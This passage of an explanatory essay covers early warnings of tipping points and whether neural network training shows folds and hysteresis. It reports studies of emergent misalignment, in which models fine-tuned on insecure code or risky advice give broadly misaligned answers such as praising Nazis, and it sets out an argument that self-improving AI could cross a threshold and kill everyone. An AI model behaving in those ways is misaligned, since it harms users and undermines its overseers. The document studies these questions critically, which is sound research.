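4. **Are the thresholds up and down separate?** The gap between them should remain as the sweeps get slower. If the system never returns, the jump may be one-way, but then the evidence for the second stable state has to be stronger.
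5. **Can someone move the control parameter both ways?** If not, nobody can measure the return threshold, and the claim of hysteresis rests on a model. The next thing to check is then whether the model would still have two stable states if its feedback were somewhat weaker.

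## How much warning does a system give before it tips?

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, because its recovery rate falls to zero at the fold. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It could serve as a warning, since they can measure how fast a system recovers without knowing where its threshold is.

The most direct test is to disturb the system and measure how long it takes to recover. Researchers can't do that to an ocean, so they usually search a long record for the effects of the random disturbances that affect every real system.

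### Variance and autocorrelation

Suppose a system is near a stable equilibrium with recovery rate k, and random disturbances of strength D (defined as for noise-induced tipping) keep pushing it. Its distance from the equilibrium, ε, follows

dε/dt = −kε + noise.

The variance V is the average of ε². Noise adds 2D to it per unit of time and recovery removes 2kV, so it settles where the two are equal:

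V = D/k.

The other usual indicator is the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the measurements are a time Δt apart, a fraction exp(−kΔt) of each deviation remains at the next measurement, and the rest of that measurement is new noise. The autocorrelation is therefore exp(−kΔt).

Both indicators rise as k falls. The table uses one measurement per unit of time, and its last column comes from the normal form of the fold.

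| Recovery rate, k | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with k = 1 | Share of the way to the fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 99% |

The time between measurements has to suit the system. If measurements are 10 time units apart, the autocorrelation is practically zero until k is well below 1. If they are 0.01 time units apart, it rises only from 0.990 to 0.999 over the whole table.

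Detecting the change also takes a lot of data. With 100 measurements at k = 1 and 100 at k = 0.5, the two autocorrelation estimates differ by about twice the standard error of the difference, which is barely enough to detect. Measuring ten times as often raises this to about 2.8 standard errors. Measuring even more often adds almost nothing, because neighbouring measurements are nearly identical. Beyond that, only a longer record helps, but the control parameter keeps changing during the recording.

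Suppose r in the normal form starts at −0.25 and rises by 0.001 per unit of time. The recovery rate has halved after about 188 time units, and the fold comes after 250. A window of 100 time units centred on the halving ends about 12 time units before the fold. If r rises ten times more slowly, a window of the same length centred on the halving ends about 575 time units before the fold.

### A lake with extra bass

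Carpenter and colleagues (2011) looked for these signals in a whole lake and reported the experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. According to Seekell (2023), who took part, they used two small neighbouring lakes in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. One began with 39 adult largemouth bass. Over three years the researchers added more bass to it in batches of 12 or 15, and left the other lake alone for comparison. They expected the bass to reorganise the food web, so that water fleas would increase and eat more of the algae, with the numbers of both swinging during the change.

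Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing, but after the change had begun. Swings between water fleas and algae also raise the variance, even when recovery isn't slowing. The comparison lake makes weather an unlikely explanation, but this was one experiment on one altered lake. The yeast experiment is cleaner evidence for the theory, because Dai and colleagues had located the fold and found that fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer as the populations approached it.

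Carpenter said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the early-warning method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Putting a date on a collapse

Rising indicators suggest that a system is losing stability, but predicting when it will tip requires further assumptions. Near a fold, k² is proportional to the distance remaining to it. If the control parameter moves at a constant speed, k² therefore falls linearly, and the system should tip around the time k² reaches zero.

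Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) made such a forecast in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimating a collapse around the middle of the century if emissions follow their current path. Press coverage reposted in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives a range of 2025 to 2095. *Timing the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) sets out the forecast's assumption that the control parameter changes linearly towards its critical value. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also calculated how uncertain the indicators are for a record of a given length, which is better than just looking for an upward trend.

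The World Climate Research Programme says that continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, so the forecast relies on sea-surface temperatures as an indirect record. It also says that recent assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a full collapse unlikely this century.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, replied that nobody can date the collapse by this kind of extrapolation. They object to its assumptions and to the quality of the data, and maintain that the date would be unpredictable even if the circulation does have a tipping point and is approaching it.

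A small error in the measured recovery rate can shift the predicted tipping date by decades. Suppose the recovery rate k falls from 1.0 to 0.80 over 50 years. If k² keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches zero 89 years later. If the final rate is really 0.75, it reaches zero after 64 years, and if the rate is 0.85, after 130 years.

Perfect measurements would not be enough either, because k², the square of the recovery rate, follows a straight line only near the fold. In the lake equation, the recovery rate is 0.899 at an inflow of 0.53 and 0.725 at an inflow of 0.60. Squaring those two rates and extending a straight line through them puts the fold at 0.73, but the lake tips at 0.660, so a forecast made at 0.60 would predict more than twice the actual remaining margin.

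Changes in how people collect data can also look like a loss of stability. If early measurements contain random errors as large as the real fluctuations, the measured autocorrelation is only half the true one. As instruments improve, the measured value would rise from 0.18 to the true value of 0.37 with no change in the ocean. Ben-Yami and colleagues raise a similar worry about gaps in the record, which were more common in some periods than others, and about the methods used to fill them.

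They still think these statistics are good at showing which parts of the climate have become less stable. This more modest use seems the right one for the circulation, since it needs no assumption about how far away the threshold is.

### Misses and false alarms

A system can tip without any warning of this kind. Noise can tip it even if conditions don't change. In the normal form at r = −0.25, the recovery rate is 1 and the autocorrelation is 0.37, both shortly before a random jump and thousands of time units earlier.

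Rate-induced tipping poses a similar problem. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) points out that the stable state need not lose its stability in such cases, so the usual indicators may fail. In the earlier example of a moving equilibrium, the recovery rate is 1 at every fixed λ. If the speed increased gradually from zero to the critical 0.25, fluctuations around the system's trailing position would slow down, but a sudden ramp leaves no time to observe this.

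False alarms have several causes. If the noise doubles in strength, the variance doubles too, but the autocorrelation stays the same, so it makes sense to require both indicators to rise. That check is not enough if the disturbances start to last longer. Suppose k stays at 1, so the system recovers as quickly as before, but disturbances that used to last about 0.2 time units now last about 2, with no change in size. The autocorrelation then rises from 0.46 to 0.85 and the variance quadruples.

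Recovery can also slow down when no jump is ahead. This happens before a transcritical bifurcation, where a population may dwindle smoothly to zero, and even on a steep, reversible curve. In the cubic with a = −0.1, which has no fold, the recovery rate falls from about 1.25 to 0.1 as λ rises from −0.3 to 0, which looks like the usual warning of a tipping point, but it increases again as λ rises further.

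Many tests of the indicators use historical records of systems known to have tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed that testing only such cases makes the indicators seem better than they are. They simulated systems in which tipping happened purely by chance, selected the runs that tipped, and found warning signals in them unusually often. A system that tips by chance first has to move away from its equilibrium, and this can look like a loss of stability. Experiments with replicates avoid the problem.

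Even when an indicator passes a fair test, most of its alarms can be false if tipping is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes will tip in the next decade, and an indicator catches 80% of those and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. It will give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Predictors that learn from examples

Neural networks can learn to recognise warning signs that variance and autocorrelation miss. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reviews predictors of this kind, which researchers train on many simulated records from the normal forms of bifurcations and from models of rate-induced tipping. They can give earlier warnings than critical slowing down, but they are prone to false alarms, especially on systems unlike those in their training data. A newer type, which adapts to examples supplied with the record, was trained on bifurcation-induced tipping and had reasonable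 skill on the other two kinds of tipping.

Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (October 2026) presents another approach. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues describe it in detail in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023). They train a network to predict a system's future using only data from before any tipping point, then run it far ahead and check its predictions against a physical law that the real system must obey, such as conservation of mass. Because the training data include nothing from after tipping, the predictions should break the law once they reach that point. The date of the first large violation is the predicted tipping date.

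How large a violation should count depends on how often the network breaks the law by mistake. The researchers measure this on n calibration samples and correct for sampling error by a margin of

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the whole guarantee fails. With δ = 0.05 and 100 samples the margin is 0.14, so the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 14%. Guaranteeing 5% takes about 740 samples. The guarantee covers false alarms only, and says nothing about missed tipping points.

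In a simplified model of low clouds, which break up when carbon dioxide is high, the network predicted the break-up 2.45 years ahead with an error of about 10 days. It used only conservation of mass, with a tolerated false-alarm rate of 7%. The other main test was a simulated wing that tilts until it stalls. Networks trained on a smooth flow predicted the stall in a more turbulent flow, which first went through another transition that was absent from their training data. The researchers report that the traditional indicators were unreliable in their test systems.

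These results are impressive, but the test systems were all simulations with known physics. A society coming to rely on AI has no conservation law to check a prediction against, and a network in training doesn't obviously have one either.

### Warnings during the training of AI models

Critical slowing down can give a warning only if someone measures the system often, disturbances are small, and the system stays near a stable state. Many quantities of interest in AI don't stay near a stable state. For example, the share of people who use AI has mostly been rising, so it has had no equilibrium to fluctuate around.

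Training a neural network is more promising. A computer can record the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, at every step. Each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds small disturbances, or noise. But it is doubtful that the network is ever near a stable state, since training is meant to keep changing it. The noise may also change for reasons unrelated to a threshold. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the strength of the noise as proportional to the learning rate (the size of each step) divided by the batch size, and engineers routinely change the learning rate during training.

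Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested statistics much like the two usual indicators. They trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to add numbers, and tried to predict spikes in the loss up to 500 steps ahead. They set the alarm thresholds on one group of runs and tested them on another, which contained 23 spikes.

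| Statistic | Spikes predicted | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive deviations from trend (size of the weights) | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Standard deviation around the trend (loss) | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Largest attention score | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

The hit rates are excellent, but the figures imply about one false alarm for every spike predicted. The hit rates are also weak evidence of critical slowing down, because the search for rules allowed a fall in a statistic to trigger an alarm as well as a rise, and because the lowest recent loss, which measures neither slowness nor variability, predicted spikes just as well.

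Other studies found larger fluctuations at the jump itself. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), a model's accuracy on single problems rose suddenly, and the variance of its accuracy peaked during the rise. The variance would also peak during a gradual rise, because an answer that is correct with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports more varied errors during a transition, and only suggests that such measures could give early warnings.

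Several researchers have looked for warnings of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions. In all 10 of their runs, this measure fell below about 0.61 before grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps. The measure also fell in a different type of network, but no grokking followed, so a threshold from one design can give false alarms in another.

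In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. On a task of translating commands into actions, the measure rose sharply before grokking in 11 of 12 runs and gave no signal in the other. On a task with nested brackets, it rose sharply before grokking in at least 14 of 15 runs. The lead time ranged from 17% to 98% of the time to grokking, so the signal is a poor guide to when grokking will happen.

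Xu also reports no false positives, but bases this on the fact that the six comparison runs never grokked, which doesn't show that they raised no alarm. In Xu's earlier experiments, the measure still rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, and the alarm rule requires only a tenfold rise above a minimum level.

*Noise-Driven Escape* argues from a simple model that grokking is an escape driven by noise. If so, there may be no critical slowing down beforehand. The time to escape would depend exponentially on the batch size divided by the learning rate, and a network could leave its old state while that state was still stable.

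The most careful forecasts so far rely on an earlier change inside the network rather than on slowing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Before a small transformer can do this, it normally develops a component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points. When this component formed predicted the order in which the networks acquired induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of training. The best rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

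Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new networks. The predicted interval, 300 steps wide, contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the component and the ability, so the rule would have failed. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting induction at about 1.19 times the alarm time, which worked in all 5 further runs.

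To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not acquire induction, for example because their data contained no repetition. At first the rule gave no false alarms. But in a language where attending to the previous word was useful even without induction, the component still formed, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction was blocked. All 10 false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of induction itself.

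*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also predicts abilities from components that form earlier. Its predictions were off by 8.7%, compared with 42.5% for components chosen at random. The ability's curve was flat beforehand, so measuring only the ability would have given no warning. The overall loss may hide such jumps too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills abruptly, which together produce a smooth curve.

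Forecasts of this kind require knowing the precursor in advance, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. A laboratory that trains a single large model also has no blocked runs on which to measure false alarms. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing the training data that a capability needs, which is possible in principle at any scale.

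## Do neural networks pass through saddle-node bifurcations in training?

Some neural networks do pass through saddle-node bifurcations in training. In one simplified kind of network, the bifurcation can be derived with pen and paper. In the large language models behind chatbots, experiments have found abrupt changes and hints of dependence on history, but nobody has located an equilibrium that disappears.

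During training, a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are the state variables, and the settings engineers choose are the control parameters. Some networks also have internal activity that changes over time while they run. For that activity, the slowly changing weights are the control parameters. Saddle-node bifurcations can occur in either case.

### A penalty that erases what a network has learned

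Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Engineers often add a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The strength of this penalty, β, is the control parameter.

In such a network, each learnable feature (a pattern that links inputs to outputs) can be treated separately. If the feature has strength η in the data and the network reproduces it with strength λ, then *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ersoy and Wiesner, gives the equilibria for L layers as the solutions of

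λ − η + βλ^(2/L − 1) = 0,

together with λ = 0, where the network has not learned the feature at all.

Three layers are enough for a fold. If each layer contributes the same weight w, then λ = w³, and training changes w at the rate

dw/dt = w²(η − w³) − βw.

The first term is the pull of the data. It contains positive feedback, because the pull on each layer's weight is proportional to the product of the other two. The second term is the pull of the penalty. Apart from w = 0, the equilibria satisfy

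β = (η − λ)λ^(1/3).

The right-hand side is zero at λ = 0 and λ = η, and reaches its maximum of 3(η/4)^(4/3) at λ = η/4. If β is below that maximum, there are two solutions, one stable and one unstable. They meet when β equals the maximum, and for larger β only λ = 0 remains.

For a feature of strength 0.8, the fold is at β = 0.351. The last two columns of the table show how much higher the loss is at the ridge than at each stable state.

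| Penalty, β | Dividing point, λ | Learned state, λ | Ridge above unlearned state | Ridge above learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 0.0008 | 0.198 |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.557 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.064 | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.343 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 |

These values come from solving the equation and differ from some of the printed ones. For β = 0.32, Ersoy and Wiesner put the dividing point at 0.41, with a ridge 0.003 above the unlearned state. Their main formula for the loss also lacks a factor of L in the penalty. Taken literally, it would replace β with β/L in the equilibrium equation and move the fold to 1.05. Their simulations support the equation without that change. Networks trained on features of strength 0.8 and 0.9 had sharp transitions at penalties of 0.36 and 0.42, close to the 0.351 and 0.411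 that the equation predicts.

Lowering the penalty again does not bring the feature back. The slope of dw/dt at w = 0 is −β, so the unlearned state is stable for every positive β. It would lose stability only in a transcritical bifurcation at β = 0, which the penalty cannot cross because it is never negative. The jump is therefore one-way, like that of the biochemical switch. To recover the feature, noise or a restart with larger weights has to put each layer's weight above a threshold, which is about 0.125 at β = 0.1.

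With two layers, the equation becomes λ = η − β. The feature then fades smoothly as the penalty grows and returns along the same path when the penalty shrinks. Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that linear networks have no transition without hidden layers (those between the first and the last), a continuous transition with one hidden layer, and a discontinuous transition with two or more.

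Their discontinuous transition is a "first-order phase transition", a physics term used in many papers on neural networks. The transition point is the penalty at which the learned and unlearned states have equal loss, which is 0.295 in the table. Both states are still stable there, so a network without noise would keep the feature until the penalty reached the fold at 0.351. A paper can therefore report a first-order transition without having measured a fold, although a bistable system usually has one.

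An older calculation, *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, found a similar structure with the amount of training data as the control parameter. In its simplest case, a low-error state appears when the scaled amount of data reaches 12 and becomes preferred at about 15. The transition disappears if the weight decay penalty exceeds 0.006 in the paper's units, much as the cubic's two folds merge at the cusp.

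Linear networks can represent only straight-line relations, so practical networks are nonlinear. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports five penalty-driven transitions in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, and links them to the network learning and unlearning features. Folds therefore probably also occur outside the solvable case, but the exact thresholds from that case do not apply.

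### Is delayed learning an escape over a ridge?

Ersoy and Wiesner used the one-way jump to trap networks. They trained a three-layer network with a penalty just above the fold, so that it lost the weaker of its two features, and then lowered the penalty and continued training. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Those that had lost one feature took about 5,500 epochs, and those that had lost both needed more than 10,000.

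This is good evidence of dependence on history, since the final penalty was the same in all three cases. The size of that penalty is less certain, because it is 0.32 in the text but 0.03 in the figure caption. At 0.32, the ridge above the learned state is only a third as high as the one above the unlearned state, so noise should make networks forget the feature more readily than they learn it. At 0.03, the ridge above the unlearned state is only about 0.00002. Neither value fits the long wait well without further explanation.

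They also tested the escape-time formula's prediction that the wait grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, because larger batches and smaller steps make training less noisy. In 50 runs at each of five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, the logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in this ratio, as predicted (R² = 0.991).

A smaller learning rate slows all learning, so some of this fit is unsurprising. If the wait were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same five points would still give an R² of about 0.91. The reported fit is clearly better than that. The batch size was 64 throughout, and varying it would be a useful independent test because that would change the noise without changing the step size.

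There is also a theoretical reason not to take the escape-time formula for granted. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) studied deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a table. They proved that, for small enough penalties and learning rates, batch noise can make a network lose features but never regain them. Ordinary heat-like noise would allow jumps in both directions, but batch noise in each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so it shrinks faster than the penalty's pull as the weights approach zero. The theorem doesn't rule out the escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner observed, since their learning rates may have been too large for it to apply.

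The larger claim is that such escapes explain grokking, the delayed step from memorising to generalising. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network on only 25 examples, and its error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply. But they had started that network in the trapped state. Networks that grok usually start from random weights, and in the earlier experiment networks that started that way did not get trapped. So a trap can produce a delay that looks like grokking, but it remains to be shown that ordinary grokking networks are trapped.

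Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose a different cause for grokking. Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle, and the molecules then rearrange very slowly. In their account, memorising corresponds to the fast cooling and grokking to the slow rearrangement.

The researchers tested the idea on small transformers learning arithmetic. They estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If a bottleneck separated memorising from generalising, there would be few settings in between. They found no such bottleneck, and generalising settings far outnumbered memorising ones. They also built a training method that almost eliminated the delay before generalising, without any weight penalty. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts the same interpretation, noting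 that ordinary training spends a long time among the rarer settings that generalise poorly, even though those that generalise well are accessible.

This is evidence against a ridge but does not rule one out. The estimate combines all settings with the same loss and accuracy, so a ridge could still lie across the route training takes.

Grokking may not require a loss barrier or glassy dynamics. With a small weight penalty, a network can fit its training data quickly, then drift towards smaller weights while fitting the data equally well. If the solutions with smaller weights generalise better, test accuracy improves late. The drift's speed is proportional to the penalty, so halving the penalty would roughly double the delay.

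Copying a network in the middle of its plateau and training the copies on different random batches could distinguish these accounts. The copies should grok at widely varying times if batch noise has to push them over a ridge, and at about the same time if they are drifting. Training on all the data at every step removes batch noise. Neel Nanda and colleagues observed grokking under those conditions in 2023, so escape driven by batch noise cannot be the only cause.

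### Ghosts in networks with memory

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, which lets it hold information over time. When trained on memory tasks, such networks often show no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, trace one form of this pattern to the ghost of a saddle-node bifurcation.

Their simplest model is the normal form itself, dx/dt = r + x², where x is the network's activity and training adjusts r. The task is to output 0 until time T and then switch to 1. If x starts at zero, in the middle of the ghost, it takes half the usual passage time to escape:

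delay = π/(2√r).

The network can therefore solve the task by making r about 2.47/T², which is 0.025 for a delay of 10 time units and 0.00025 for a delay of 100. Longer delays require training to bring the network closer to the fold.

This helps explain the abruptness. Suppose r starts at 1 and training lowers it at a steady speed. By the time r reaches 0.1, the delay has grown only from 1.6 to 5. Almost all the increase to 100 comes as r falls from 0.1 towards zero, so a network learning a long delay may seem to make little progress until just before it succeeds.

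The same steepness makes training fragile. If one step is slightly too large, r becomes negative and a stable equilibrium appears. The activity settles there and the output stays at 0. Small changes in r no longer alter the output, so training gets almost no signal about which way to change r. Dinc and colleagues call this region a no-learning zone. They find that the largest safe learning rate falls as a power of the delay.

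Making the output less confident helps, because the output then varies a little with x even when the answer is wrong. Letting training adjust the network's connections in more independent directions also helps. Dinc and colleagues found ghosts before abrupt improvements in small recurrent networks with restricted connections, and tested their account on standard memory tasks in networks without that restriction.

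The fold here is in the activity of the running network, which succeeds by staying just past it, so an abrupt improvement in training does not mean that the training process itself has crossed a fold. The successful case has no hysteresis. Only the no-learning zone makes a change hard to reverse, and that difficulty depends on the training method, since someone could reset r by hand.

A Hopfield network stores a pattern as a stable equilibrium and recalls it by settling there from a distorted version of the pattern. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) repeatedly exposed a Hopfield network of 81 artificial neurons to six random patterns. They then froze the weights at different stages of learning and looked for the stable states that existed at each stage.

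The network gained and lost memories through bifurcations. The same kinds of bifurcation made it lose memories both while it was still learning one set of patterns and when it switched to another. Freezing the weights is the right way to look for these bifurcations because it holds the control parameters constant. Some of them could be pitchfork rather than saddle-node bifurcations, because the frozen network behaves identically if the sign of every neuron is reversed.

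### Does preference tuning leave a lasting mark?

Engineers often finish a language model by training it on pairs of answers, so that it favours the ones people prefer. If this training had hysteresis, a setting that was briefly too strong could do damage that correcting the setting later would not undo. Pollanen (2026) reports such an effect in *The Viscosity of Logic*.

The control parameter was a setting in direct preference optimisation, a common training method. Pollanen treats a higher value as more "alignment pressure", although in the method's standard derivation a higher value keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The test for dependence on history works under either reading.

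Pollanen first trained three models, each with about 7 billion weights, at 13 pressures from 0.0005 to 0.1. A positive score on logic questions meant that a model favoured the right answers. The scores of Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly, and those of LLaMA-2-7B stayed negative. Mistral-7B scored above zero only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen describes as a narrow band with sharp edges. But its score at 0.009, inside the band, was negative. Each score also came from only three questions, so random variation could account for much of this pattern.

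The hysteresis test compared two ways of reaching a pressure of 0.01. Five runs spent 200 steps at 0.01, and another five spent 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The average logic score was 0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.032). A second statistical test, which makes fewer assumptions, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give with five pairs. The difference is reasonably convincing, though the sample is tiny.

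The cause is much less clear, because the detour also involved twice as much training. If long training of this kind lowers logic scores at any pressure, 400 steps at 0.01 would have lowered them just as much, and Pollanen reports no such comparison. Nor did anyone continue the detour runs at 0.01 to see whether the scores recovered, so the effect could be a lag instead of hysteresis. The result justifies running both checks, but it does not yet show that preference tuning has two stable states.

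### Inducing and undoing broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems a promising place to look for hysteresis, because researchers can train a model on harmful examples, then on harmless ones, and compare how its behavior changes in each direction.

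In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained fresh copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each of several mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, to measure how misbehaviour depends on the proportion of insecure code. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Training on insecure code alone makes the model misbehave widely, so the rate of misaligned answers must rise steeply as the proportion of insecure code approaches 100%.

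The same models gave a very different curve when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time at a 20% share of insecure code and 25.0% at a 90% share, so most of the rise had happened by the 20% share. On some individual questions, misbehaviour appeared abruptly above a certain share, while on others it peaked and then declined. An apparent threshold in one of these curves may therefore depend more on the questions than on the model.

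Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether harmless training could reverse the misbehaviour. They took models trained only on insecure code and gave them 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless examples. After 10,000, GPT-4o's misbehaviour on ordinary questions was close to zero. With the code-like format it was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never seen the insecure code. This remaining misbehaviour matters for safety because ordinary tests would miss it, but it is weak evidence of a second stable state because more harmless training might have removed it.

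Other researchers found reversal even easier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a few correct answers were enough to suppress the misbehaviour, even when they came from a different subject, but warns that this may not hold for other kinds of misaligned behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026), misaligned models learned to imitate a well-behaved one, using 800 of the examples that had caused the misbehaviour. One model's rate of misbehaviour fell from about 75% to 3.3%, and another's from about 70% to 0.4%.

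In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of hysteresis. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence of safe, risky, then safe advice. Throughout both, they checked the model's answers to eight harmless questions.

Risky advice quickly made the model misbehave, about 40 safe examples largely corrected it, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. Taken alone, these first results suggested a one-way switch, in which a short correction gives lasting protection.

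But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the lasting protection disappeared, and the second round of risky advice caused misbehaviour again. They also did not find a sharp internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misbehaviour. Researchers have rarely moved a model in both directions and then checked what caused the apparent memory, and here the results weakened the case for hysteresis.

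The measure can create or hide a threshold, as the beach closures did for the lake. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. A gradual decline in alignment scores would look abrupt once many of them crossed 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that different judges or cut-offs give substantially different misalignment rates for the same answers.

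*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Models usually mastered the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Early stopping is a practical way to avoid crossing a threshold, whether or not it is a fold.

### Why separately trained models cannot show hysteresis

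The best-known abrupt changes in AI appear in comparisons of models of different sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* summarises a 2022 study by Jason Wei and colleagues, who plotted accuracy against size for several families of language models. On tasks such as arithmetic, small models did little better than chance, and accuracy rose steeply above a certain size.

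Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get ten symbols right to earn any credit, and gets each one right with probability p. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The score seems to jump suddenly, even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

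Even a real jump in such a curve would not be evidence of hysteresis, because each of these models starts from new random weights and carries over nothing from the training of smaller ones. Going through the models from smallest to largest therefore gives the same points as going from largest to smallest.

This kind of comparison can miss hysteresis, as the lake example shows. If we dug a new lake for every level of phosphorus inflow and filled each one with clear water, the lakes would stay clear up to an inflow of 0.660 and turn murky above it. We wouldn't learn that an existing murky lake stays murky until the inflow falls to 0.389. A lake with a steep but reversible response and no second stable state could give a similar curve.

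Many other results in this field have the same limit. Pollanen's main comparison of 13 pressures restarted from the original model each time, and so did the experiments with mixtures of insecure code. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) maps the boundary between memorising and generalising across 384 configurations of small networks. If each network was trained from scratch, the map can locate the boundary but can't show whether it would shift if the settings were changed gradually in the opposite direction during training.

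To test for hysteresis in model size, researchers could add neurons to a single model in small steps, training it until it settles after each step, and then remove them in the same way. If an ability appeared at one size and vanished only at a much smaller one, and the gap remained when they trained for longer at each step, size would have two thresholds. The weight penalty, the learning rate and the mix of training data are easier to vary in both directions, because changing them doesn't require rebuilding the network.

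## Could the growth of AI capability itself jump in this way?

The growth of AI capability could jump in this way, but no measurement so far shows a fold. The most natural model of AI speeding up its own development has a threshold but no fold.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that AI will probably cross a threshold, possibly through this feedback loop. They compare the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one new neutron on average and grows explosively if it releases slightly more. Adding a little uranium can push the reaction past that point without changing how individual collisions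 work.

They also point out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. They say nobody knows how far AI is from a threshold like this. Their case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone does not depend on such a threshold, since it requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people.

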